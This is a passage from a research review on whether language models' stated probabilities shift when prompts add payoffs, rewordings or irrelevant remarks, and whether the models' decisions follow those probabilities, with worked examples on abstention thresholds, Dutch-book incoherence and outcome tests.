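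With direct answers, training cut the excess distortion to between 0.02 and 0.12, and every model improved on every group of test prompts. The lowest values could be an artefact of round numbers. New framings raised the distortion by at most 0.02, while new domains raised it two- to threefold. Decision errors, by contrast, were about as common in new domains as in familiar ones, but rose with new framings of the payoffs. When training had excluded every framing of the same kind as the test framing, between 16% and 43% of direct choices still contradicted the stated probability.

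The examples for step-by-step training contained the model's own reasoning about the evidence, with the final number replaced by the reference belief, followed by a correct calculation of the costs. This training reduced belief distortion in the four smaller models but gave no clear benefit for the largest model in each family, whose distortion in some tests was at least as high as with prompting alone. In the task with missing costs, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter Qwen models distorted their beliefs more after this training than before any training. The method was much better at improving decisions. On familiar framings, the decisions of the largest Gemma and the two larger Qwen models contradicted the models' own numbers less than 2% of the time.

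These results could mean that the models learned to keep a belief separate from the stakes, or only that they learned what to write on the "Probability" line. Every training example put the reference belief on that line, whether or not the prompt contained payoffs. A model could have learned to give the reference belief by linking each case description to a number and ignoring the text that followed. That would explain why new framings caused so little distortion, since the case description and the "Probability" line stayed the same, and why new domains caused more, since the model had no learned number for them. Even in new domains, distortion with direct answers stayed at or below 0.12, so the models didn't merely memorise numbers for particular kinds of case.

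The paper isn't entirely clear about where the reference belief for a trained model comes from. If it comes from the untrained model, some of the "distortion" in new domains may be a change in how the trained model assesses the evidence, whether or not the prompt includes payoffs.

Putting real evidence among the payoffs, such as a note that the support budget includes a place the student has already accepted, would help distinguish a stable belief from a stable report. A model with a sound belief should change its stated probability, while a model that has learned to ignore everything after the case description would not. Another test would be to ask only for a decision and vary the payoffs until the decision changes. If the model always states 0.35 when asked for a probability but switches to HOLD once the threshold passes 0.60, training has made its stated probability stable but not a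 reliable predictor of its decisions.

### Penalties for wrong answers

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes over a much wider range in question answering, where the probability is the model's stated confidence in its own answer. They told ten models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose λ points and abstaining would earn nothing, with λ ranging from 0 to 100. At confidence c, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ, so it beats abstaining when c is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.909 for a penalty of 10 and 0.990 for a penalty of 100.

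Stated confidence barely changed with the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, each model's average confidence at penalties of 10 or more was within 0.02 of its average over all penalties. The models also kept answering when they should have abstained. At the higher penalties, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67, well below the threshold, and its choice to answer or abstain was consistent with its stated confidence on only 26% of questions. When the researchers used its stated confidence to apply the threshold for it, its average score rose from −0.537 to −0.087 (after dividing by 1 + λ to make scores comparable across penalties). Instructing it to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

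The paper's abstract presents confidence that isn't "cost-aware" as part of the models' failure, but an appendix describes it as desirable that confidence stays stable when the penalty changes. The appendix is right, because a penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be correct, so the failure is in the models' decisions.

Flat average confidence in this experiment is compatible with the large shifts that Yamin and colleagues found. All of Wang and colleagues' prompts included a scoring scheme, even when the penalty was zero. If mentioning a scoring scheme lowered confidence by 0.10 regardless of the penalty, the average would still be the same at every penalty. The medical experiment supports this possibility, since notices about two different scoring rules shifted probabilities by almost the same amount. Yamin and colleagues compared prompts with payoffs to prompts without them,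 so their measure includes any such effect. The average could also stay flat if confidence rose on some questions and fell on others.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used models' decisions to look for signs that their beliefs changed. Moon prompted 12 versions of small open models to abstain if their chance of being correct was below a stated threshold. As the threshold rises, a model whose belief stays the same may stop answering a question, but it should never start. On average, the models broke this rule at least once on 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%. Either the threshold had changed the model's confidence or the model was deciding inconsistently. Moon can't say which, because the experiment recorded confidence only with a prompt that told the models never to abstain.

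Inconsistent decisions alone could explain the result. In a further test, Moon stated the chance that a candidate answer was correct, so the models didn't have to estimate it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models scored 0.037. Some models partly relied on their own estimate instead of the stated chance, so the test didn't fully control the probabilities they used. But it shows that a model can respond badly to stakes even when its probability isn't distorted.

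The way a prompt offers the option to abstain can affect the abstention rate far more than the stakes do. At a threshold of 0.75, Moon raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% by adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found a similar imbalance when they announced separate payoffs for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4, GPT-5 mini should answer only when its confidence is above 0.70. It abstained on 48% of the questions that it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 should raise the threshold to 0.994, but the model still abstained on only 47% of those questions. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 increased the share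 to 78%. A model maximising its score would then have abstained every time, but GPT-5 mini still answered about two thirds of the questions that it could get right.

Payoffs also seemed to affect stated confidence in this study. The full prompt contained the payoffs, a request for confidence and some principles about honesty. When Zong and colleagues removed the payoffs, calibration error over all questions rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The payoffs may have affected confidence indirectly, by changing whether the model abstained. When it abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess and its confidence in that guess, and these confidences tended to be low, with a peak near 0.3. A model that has just answered "I don't know" may state a lower confidence than it would have at the outset.

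*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring confidence before the prompt mentions any threshold. The researchers show the model its earlier answer and ask it to choose from ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Whether the model abstained in the later phase varied with both the threshold and this earlier confidence. This design can test whether confidence guides behaviour, but not whether a threshold changes confidence. To test that, researchers would have to measure confidence in both phases while holding the answer fixed.

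### The same chance, described as success or failure

A model's advice can change with the wording even when the prompt supplies the probability. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, education or careers, and law. In one, the user is considering investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. One version of the prompt gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the other gives a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one. The model must answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

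Across seven models, the recommendation differed between the two descriptions in 32.4% of cases. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of all cases, and every other change was to or from "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" when the description gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. The rate of change ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, and was 33% for GPT-5.

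To compare the effect with ordinary repetition, the researchers gave three of the models 32 of the scenarios, reworded as more natural conversation, and generated three replies to each prompt. Replies to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, and replies to the two descriptions disagreed 34.3% of the time. Stating both chances in a single sentence reduced disagreement between the descriptions to 6.7%, about the same as between replies to the same prompt. Telling the model to look past the wording reduced it only to 22.8%.

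This is strong evidence that wording changes advice by more than chance, but it doesn't show that wording changes beliefs about events, because the models never had to estimate the probability of success. They rated the proposed action 0.29 points riskier on a five-point scale when they read about failure, but that rating can combine the chance of a bad outcome with how bad it would be. Most of the scenarios also leave out how much the user would gain or lose, so the decision threshold is unknown and "uncertain" may often be a sensible answer.

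### Why small and large models may differ

The small models in the payoff experiment appear much less stable than GPT-5 was when it read about scoring rules. The two studies use different measures, and converting them to a common one widens the gap. If shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, the excess distortion of 0.16 to 0.24 with direct answers corresponds to a root-mean-square shift of about 0.20 to 0.30. The estimate for GPT-5 with high reasoning under the squared-error notice was about 0.04, and the true shift may have been zero.

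Size is one possible reason, since small models may be worse at distinguishing costs from evidence. But Llama 4 Scout shifted by about 0.21 in the medical experiment, as much as some of these much smaller models. Like them, it answered without a separate reasoning stage. Qwen3.5 has a built-in reasoning mode, but Yamin and colleagues switched it off to score only the reasoning they had asked for. Models that have learned to reason at length may be better at distinguishing costs from evidence, whereas asking a small model to think step by step did not reliably prevent these shifts.

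The prompts also differ. A scoring notice adds a few sentences before an unchanged question. The payoff prompts replace the direct question about the event with actions and a decision, and some include prices that could be informative. Even a capable model might change its answer more in response to these changes than to a scoring notice.

Small models don't always adjust their numbers to the stakes. Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including Gemma-3n-E4B, a small relative of the Gemma models in the payoff experiment. Its average confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.880 across all penalties and 0.875 across the high ones. This result is only loosely comparable to the payoff experiment, because it measures confidence in an answer and that confidence was near the top of the scale throughout. Still, the decision setting may have moved the small models' estimates more than the amounts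 at stake did. Giving the six small models the medical scoring notices, and giving GPT-5 the eight payoff framings, would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt.

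## Control experiments: rewording, answer format and irrelevant remarks

The shifts that Yamin and colleagues found with payoff prompts are too large for repetition to explain, but the longer text or new wording could account for part of them. Control prompts can show how large that part is.

Suppose a paragraph about costs moves each student's estimated chance of dropping out by 0.20, and an equally long paragraph about the college library moves it by 0.12. If both paragraphs raise every estimate, the cost information accounts for the extra 0.08. If the library paragraph is as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it, and the cost information adds a separate effect, the squares subtract and the cost information accounts for √(0.20² − 0.12²) = 0.16. A fair comparison therefore needs the direction and size of each change, measured on the same cases with the same model. The studies below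 don't make this full comparison, but they show how much ordinary changes of text can move a model's estimates.

### Rewording the request

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions from four factual datasets, with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They always took the most likely token so that sampling noise wouldn't affect the comparison. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the model's confidence across the wordings that led to the same answer as the default wording. Their *robustness* score is one minus the average of these standard deviations.

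Stated confidence scored 0.99 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.98 on PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. These scores mean that the average standard deviation was only 0.01 to 0.02.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the score can't fall below 0.5. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues applied the same formula to an estimator that answered 0 or 1 at random, and it still scored 0.72. An average can also hide a few large shifts. If the standard deviation were 0.20 on one question in ten and zero on the rest, the score would be 0.98.

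A model that always states 95% confidence would get a perfect score for stability under rewording. To detect this, the researchers also measured *sensitivity*, which is how much more a model's confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Stated confidence scored 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, so when a model gave conflicting answers to the same question, it was about equally confident in each. Some of the stability under rewording is therefore probably due to stated confidence hardly changing in response to anything. On PopQA, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.61.

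Larger models did slightly better on the new measures, but this is weak evidence that small models' stated confidence is more fragile. The trend was inconsistent across methods and model families, and it combines stated confidence with other estimates of confidence, such as token probabilities. Ten ordinary paraphrases don't test a deliberate attack, in which someone searches for the wording that changes a model's confidence the most.

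Kale (2026), in *Look It Up*, tested two larger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 factual questions with two prompts. One asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer, and the other asked it to accompany the answer with a confidence score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet without web search, and at 0.84 and 0.86 with web search. Kale takes this as evidence that the confidence scores are reasonably stable.

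It's hard to tell from these correlations whether the rewording had any effect. If confidence has a standard deviation of 0.25 between questions and 0.10 between repetitions, two runs of the *same* prompt would have an expected correlation of 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.10²), or 0.86. Kale set the temperature to zero, which should reduce the variation between repetitions to below 0.10, but didn't report a correlation between repeated runs.

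Some rewordings should change the answer. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang described an everyday situation, asked how likely a statement about it was, and asked again in a separate session with an added sentence that made the statement more or less likely. One version introduced that sentence with "Here is something else you learned" and the other with "Someone said that". Hearsay is weaker evidence, so the second version should move the stated probability less in the expected direction. It did so in 13 of 15 model set-ups, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points.

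The hearsay version also led to more movement in the wrong direction. For OLMo-2, a small open model, the share of such cases rose from 16% to 22%. Jhang concludes that hearsay does more than shrink the movement. But some of the increase could be noise, because two identical calls to OLMo-2 differed by an average of 7.7 points, and noise of that size reverses small movements more often than large ones.

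### Changing the answer format

Changing the form of the answer had a much larger effect in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. The researchers tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions from PopQA and SimpleQA and on mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH. They asked for confidence in three formats:

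- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to fixed probabilities
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a correct answer, a loss of 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

Before the experiment, the researchers set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. A *rank correlation* compares the order of two sets of numbers and ignores the distances between them. The correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and the decision to answer, and 0.247 between labels and that decision.

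Of 15,000 numerical answers, 13,121 were 90 or higher, so a difference of a few points could move a question a long way up or down the ranking. But models also passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more, even though the stated scoring makes answering better than passing whenever the chance of being correct is above 2/3. Small differences near the top of the scale therefore don't explain all of the disagreement.

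The paper's abstract describes the prompts as "slightly different", which fits two paraphrases but not these three formats. The answer-or-pass format also introduces payoffs and a decision, so it isn't a pure control. The comparison between numbers and labels is cleaner because neither includes stakes.

### Why a correlation can't measure the shift

A correlation of 0.126 and a robustness score of 0.98 seem to contradict each other, but they measure different things. In this invented example, a model gives probabilities for five students under two pairs of prompts:

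| Student | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The answers to prompts A and B have a correlation of exactly 1, although every answer differs by 0.20. A college that supports students above 0.50 would therefore make a different decision about student 3 depending on which prompt it used. The answers to prompts C and D differ by at most 0.04, yet their correlation is zero.

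The same thing could happen with the Qwen2.5 model family, which Xia and colleagues also tested. If a model picked its confidence at random between 0.90 and 1.00 each time the wording changed, the standard deviation would be about 0.03 and its robustness score about 0.97. The confidences would still have almost no correlation with its choice of label.

The studies also differ in format and model size. Kale compared two nearly synonymous requests for a number, which should give more similar results than one request for a number and one for a label. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet are far more capable than a model with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and may be better at expressing the same judgement in different ways. No study here tested small and large models on the same rewordings and formats and reported both correlations and absolute differences, so we can't tell how much of the contrast is due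 to size.

For the payoff question, the average signed change and the average absolute change are more useful than a correlation. If adding a paragraph about costs raised every estimate by 0.20, the correlation between the original and new estimates would still be 1.

### Betting against a model's probabilities

An irrelevant remark is the closest control for a sentence about payoffs, because it also adds text without changing the question or the answer format. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested seven such remarks on stock forecasts. They measured incoherence, so their results show only the effects that this measure captures.

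Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 stock-days. Each prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in a given range. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 give four basic ranges, and combining them gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The model answered each question in a separate session. They tested 15 models but used an open one, GPT-OSS-120B, for the detailed experiments.

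A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can construct a Dutch book against it. Andrews and Sarkar treat each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and find the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee:

profit = max over bets b of [ min over outcomes j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i) ].

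Here p_i is the stated probability of event i, and M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The stake b_i is positive for buying a ticket and negative for selling one. The absolute values of the stakes must add up to no more than 1.

In their example, the model gave these probabilities for the scaled return z:

- 0.4000 that z is at least −1 and below 0
- 0.3833 that z is at least 0 and below 1
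- 0.8167 that z is at least −1 and below 1

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to its probability, 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If z falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third and pays out a third. Otherwise no ticket pays out, so the bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111 in both cases.

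That profit also equals the smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent. Raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them consistent, and no set of smaller corrections would. GPT-OSS-120B's average profit was 0.0021, so its answers were typically very close to coherent, and its profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, averaged 0.199, so at least one probability per stock-day typically had to change by about 0.20. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216 across the 15 models.

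### Was the incoherence random?

Andrews and Sarkar sent each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times at temperature 1, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes. The profit fell only modestly when they averaged the passes before calculating it. They conclude that random variation is not the main source of the incoherence.

The model probably counted how many of the 60 listed returns fell in each range, which would explain why its answers were so repeatable. The three probabilities in their example are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60 rounded to four decimal places. The model appears to have miscounted, since 24 and 23 make 47, not 49. Two other experiments fit this explanation. Including the correct counts in the prompt reduced incoherence, while telling the model to count for itself and then apply its judgement increased it substantially.

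The incoherence could still be random if occasional miscounts cause it, because averaging the probabilities reduces incoherence only when errors in different passes offset each other. If a model answers coherently in four passes and a miscount in the fifth gives a profit of 0.010, the average profit over the five passes is 0.002. Averaging the probabilities first reduces the miscount to a fifth of its size, so the profit is again 0.002.

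The remaining 5% of answers could be enough to produce the average incoherence. They average 0.7 of the 14 events per stock-day. If they were spread evenly, about half of the stock-days would contain at least one answer that varied, which is close to the 48 out of 100 on which the profit was at least 0.001. Miscounting by one day in one pass could produce an average profit of 0.0017. Calculating the profit only for stock-days on which all 14 answers repeated exactly would show how much incoherence remains without random variation.

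### Seven irrelevant notes

For the irrelevant remarks, Andrews and Sarkar inserted a note from "the person requesting this forecast" between the returns and the question. They compared the incoherence under each note with that under the original prompt:

| What the person mentions | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| A gut feeling that the probability is around 70% | Among the two largest increases |
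| Feeling really optimistic "about this" | Among the two largest increases |
| Being scared about what the stock might do | Significant increase |
| Having about 10% of their savings in the company | Significant increase |
| A phone battery at 70% | Significant increase |
| Having had coffee that morning | Significant increase |
| A love of gambling and big risks | Not listed among the significant increases |

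Irrelevant details increased incoherence up to about tenfold, which would raise the average profit from 0.002 to about 0.02. The effect of the coffee and the battery is the most informative, because neither is related to the stock.

The gut feeling is less clearly irrelevant. The same note accompanied all 14 questions, so the person had a 70% gut feeling that the return would be below −1 in one session and that it would *not* be in another. The model couldn't detect this contradiction, so giving the opinion a little weight might be reasonable in each session, but it would make the answers incoherent as a set. Optimism "about this" has a similar problem, since "this" could refer to the stock or to the event in the question. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that some notes may convey information, and reply that the resulting beliefs should still be coherent. Their reply works for optimism about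 the stock, but not for an opinion whose target changes with every question.

Small shifts in a model's estimates can increase incoherence tenfold. Suppose a model gives the four basic ranges probabilities of 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15, which sum to 1. The gut-feeling note then pulls every estimate 5% of the way towards 0.70, so these four become 0.1775, 0.3675, 0.3675 and 0.1775. Each has changed by less than 0.03, but they now sum to 1.09, and a bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket on each is guaranteed a profit of 0.0225.

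A much larger shift can produce zero profit if the answers remain coherent, as they would if optimism raised the probability of a gain from 0.50 to 0.70 and lowered the probability of a loss from 0.50 to 0.30. The study therefore measures incoherence, not the size of the prompt shift, so we can't subtract its figures from the belief distortion in the payoff experiments. With the stated probabilities, we could calculate the shift directly by subtracting each answer without a note from the corresponding answer with one.

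Only the note about savings gives the person a financial stake, but the notes about the coffee and the battery also had significant effects on incoherence, so a note can have an effect without a stake. Andrews and Sarkar compared each note only with the original prompt, so they didn't establish that a stake has a larger effect than small talk. They also tested the notes on only one model, the most coherent of the 15 on the original prompt, and the notes may affect the other models more or less.

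Prompt length can't be the whole explanation, because adding the correct counts made the prompt longer but reduced incoherence. Relevant information can also increase incoherence, which rose substantially when the prompt named the company and included a news headline about it. A headline can justify changing all 14 probabilities, but the new ones should still be consistent with each other.

### Asking several questions at once

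Andrews and Sarkar also found that incoherence fell when they asked about an event and its complement in the same prompt, and rose when they paired less closely related events. When they asked for all 14 probabilities in one prompt, incoherence almost disappeared. The model may have adjusted its answers to add up, which would make them consistent with one another but not necessarily more accurate or less sensitive to irrelevant remarks.

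Grouping also matters in payoff experiments, because the model usually has to give a decision as well as a probability. Andrews and Sarkar relate their work to *Elicitation Matters* (2026), in which Lei and Cooper examine how sensitive models are to the way a set of queries is presented.

Asking for several estimates of a *single* probability also changes the answer. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang asked the model for either one estimate or five. When it gave five, the model also weighted each by how likely it thought that estimate was, and Jhang took the weighted average. A model that would have answered 97% might list 97%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% with weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, for an average of 90%.

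Extreme answers, meaning 5% or less or 95% or more, became less common in all 15 set-ups. For most models, the average also responded less to new evidence:

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement with evidence, one estimate | Movement with evidence, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
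| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates did not clearly move less. Moving less isn't necessarily worse, because the dataset records which way each sentence should move the estimate but not how far.

For some models, much of the loss comes from averaging, which pulls scattered estimates towards the middle. Using only the estimate with the highest weight reduced Qwen3-8B's loss from 7.9 points to 4.6. It didn't help OLMo-2, which lost 14.5 points that way and 13.7 with the weighted average. When a sentence should have raised the probability, the share of OLMo-2's moves that went the wrong way also rose, from 17% with one estimate to 41% with five. The more complicated format may have been too difficult for such a small model, though the experiment can't separate that from other differences between models.

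Asking for five estimates in one reply also did little to reduce repetition noise. Jhang sent some of the prompts twice. With one estimate per reply, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2 and 2.3 for gpt-6.1-sol. With five, they differed by 7.7, 9.5 and 2.0 points. Averaging five independent replies with the same noise would have cut these differences by more than half.

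## Tests against actions and outcomes

Suppose a college asks a model how likely a student is to drop out, and gets 0.35 every time it repeats the question, rewords it or adds irrelevant text. The college still wouldn't know whether about 35% of such students drop out, or whether a model that decides on support acts as if the chance were 0.35.

A model's stated confidence can predict its actions better than it predicts whether its answers are correct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence helped predict when each of four models would abstain, even after accounting for token probabilities, but it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, draws a similar conclusion from four models without a reasoning stage. Barkan,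 Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models whether they would succeed at a task. All were overconfident, though most predicted their successes better than chance.

### Does the outcome help predict the action?

*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of the medical study of scoring notices. It also tested whether stated probabilities account for what models do. In one session, a model read a description of a patient and stated the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, it read the same description and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

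The model never sees the true outcome. If its stated probability contains everything it has inferred about the patient's chance of being ill, then among patients with the same stated probability, those it diagnoses should be ill no more often than the rest. In symbols,

Pr(action | stated probability, outcome) = Pr(action | stated probability).

Suppose a model states a 0.30 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill, so the stated probability is calibrated. The model diagnoses 40 of the patients as ill. Of those 40, 18 (45%) are ill, compared with 12 (20%) of the other 60, so the model's diagnoses reflect information that its stated probability leaves out.

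The test does not require knowing the model's payoffs, because the same equation holds for any fixed payoffs and for many forms of risk aversion. Passing it proves little, since a model that chose both its stated probabilities and its actions at random would also pass.

All 16 combinations of task and model failed the strict version, which estimates how much information the outcome adds and checks whether the amount is above zero. To judge the size of the failures, Yamin, Tang and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the action from the stated probability, then added the outcome. The improvement ranged from none to about 23%, and was largest for DeepSeek-R1 on the fever task. When the statistical model also used the patient's details, the largest improvement fell to about 16%. This suggests that some details affected the actions directly. For example, a model might be more likely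 to diagnose older patients at the same stated probability.

Repetition noise alone can make a model fail the test, even if it acts perfectly on its beliefs. Suppose a model has calibrated beliefs of 0.10 for half of the patients and 0.30 for the other half, and it diagnoses only the second half. Because its replies vary, it sometimes states 0.20 for patients in either half. If the patients with a stated 0.20 come equally from the two halves, then among them, 30% of those it diagnoses are ill, compared with 10% of the rest. The researchers count each of the five repetitions as a separate case, which suggests that they tested single replies. If the improvement shrank as they averaged more replies, noise would be part of the explanation.

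The count of 16 failures is also less informative than the improvements in prediction. Llama 4 Scout had the highest estimate of added information on the colic task, yet adding the outcome improved prediction by only 0.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate compares each reply with its three nearest neighbours, some of which may be about the same patient and so have the same outcome. Shuffling the outcomes among patients with similar stated probabilities would show how large the estimate is when the outcome adds no information.

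Correcting the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies did not help, and the estimate of added information rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. Such a correction can change every 0.30 to 0.25, but it can't distinguish between two patients who both received 0.30, and it may give the same number to patients who had different ones.

### Stable models and consistent models

The table lists each model's stability alongside its results on the outcome test. The shifts are the noise-corrected estimates for the squared-error notice, and the last two columns show improvements averaged over the four tasks.

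| Model | Repetition spread | Prompt shift | Improvement from adding the outcome | Improvement when the patient's details are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.04 | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.08 | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.08 | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.21 | 6.1% | 2.1% |

Llama's stated probabilities moved by far the most when the prompt changed, but its results on the outcome test were about average or better. GPT-5 at minimal reasoning did worst on that test, though its probabilities moved much less. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the table doesn't support using one kind of stability in place of the other tests.

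A simpler test checks whether a model is more likely to diagnose when it states a higher probability. Yamin, Tang and colleagues sorted the replies into bands by stated probability and looked for pairs in which the higher band had significantly fewer diagnoses relative to rejections. They found reversals in only one of the 16 combinations, Llama on the diabetes task, where half of the pairs were reversed. Llama's answers there were the most repeatable in the study but the least related to its decisions. GPT-5 at high reasoning had no reversals on any task, even in comparisons that involved deferring.

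The researchers also tested coherence with the *law of iterated expectation*. It requires the probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities under each possible value of some further fact, weighted by how likely each value is:

P(event) = Σ P(event | fact has value j) × P(fact has value j).

Suppose a model gives a student a 0.35 chance of dropping out and a 0.50 chance of having a job. In separate sessions, it puts her chance of dropping out at 0.30 if she has a job and 0.50 if she doesn't. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.40, so the error is 0.05, or 14% of the original 0.35. This measure involves no bets, unlike the guaranteed profit in the stock forecasts.

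The language models typically had much larger errors than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and no language model was consistently best. Models that did well on the tests involving decisions did not reliably do well here. But random variation could account for much of the gap with the statistical model, which gives the same answer every time. If each of the student's four numbers has a repetition spread of 0.10 and the true averages are perfectly coherent, the median error with single replies is about 24% of a 0.35 estimate. Averaging five replies for each number would reduce it to about 11%.

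### Betting against a market

A market price is a decision threshold. For example, a ticket might cost $0.40 and pay $1 if an event happens. A trader who wants the highest expected profit should then bet on the event if she thinks its probability is above 0.40, and against it otherwise.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on questions from Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence that each event would happen, then gave it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model chose the side implied by its confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did worse than chance. But when betting on whether a fair coin would land heads, six of the seven models always chose the right side, so most could work out a bet when the probability was obvious.

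Noise explains some of the mismatches. If repeated replies have a spread of 0.10 and the average belief is 0.05 above the price, a single reply falls on the wrong side of the price 31% of the time. But noise can't produce mismatches in more than half of cases.

Learning from the price doesn't explain the wrong bets either. A model that starts with a probability of 0.60 and moves part of the way towards a price of 0.80 is still below the price, so it should still bet against the event. A model that bets on the more likely outcome would produce many mismatches. With a probability of 0.70 and a price of 0.90, for example, it would bet on the event when it should bet against it. Comparing questions where this rule gives the right bet with questions where it doesn't would test the explanation.

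Calibration poorly predicted whether models acted on their confidence. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the betting experiment and two others, which tested how models used a search tool and how they responded to a user who disputed an answer. This figure is imprecise because the experiments covered at most seven models, but it gives no reason to treat a good calibration score as evidence about behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiment with penalties.

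### One belief behind sixteen answers

Newer models look considerably better in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a hidden number that each reply reveals imperfectly, and test how well that number predicts the model's other replies. Their 1,500 cases cover screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of a game with hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

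For each case, nine models answered three questions about the probability and made 13 decisions. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For example, one prompt has the model screen a patient if the probability is at least 10%, another makes a missed case nine times as bad as a needless screening, and a third offers a bet to win 9 points or lose 1. All three prompts have a decision threshold of 10%.

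In the most capable models, beliefs inferred from the probability answers predicted the decisions well, and beliefs inferred from the decisions also predicted the probability answers well. Given two cases with different answers, the predictions ranked them correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the other answers combined, but in weak models it achieved much less.

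None of the decision prompts asked for a probability, so the study doesn't measure belief distortion directly, but the decisions provide indirect evidence. If the threshold is 0.10 and the description of the costs raises every belief by 0.05, the model would start acting at a reference belief of 0.05. Smolin and Wilder estimated the belief at which each model was equally likely to act or not. Of the three models they compare in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, had estimates closest to the stated thresholds. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at a higher belief than they required for an equivalent decision described in other terms, but such differences were largely absent in the strongest models.

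This is good evidence against large distortions in those models, but every stated threshold was between 5% and 33.3%, so missing the event was always the worse error. Swapping the penalties for the two kinds of error would show whether the models' beliefs change with the stakes.

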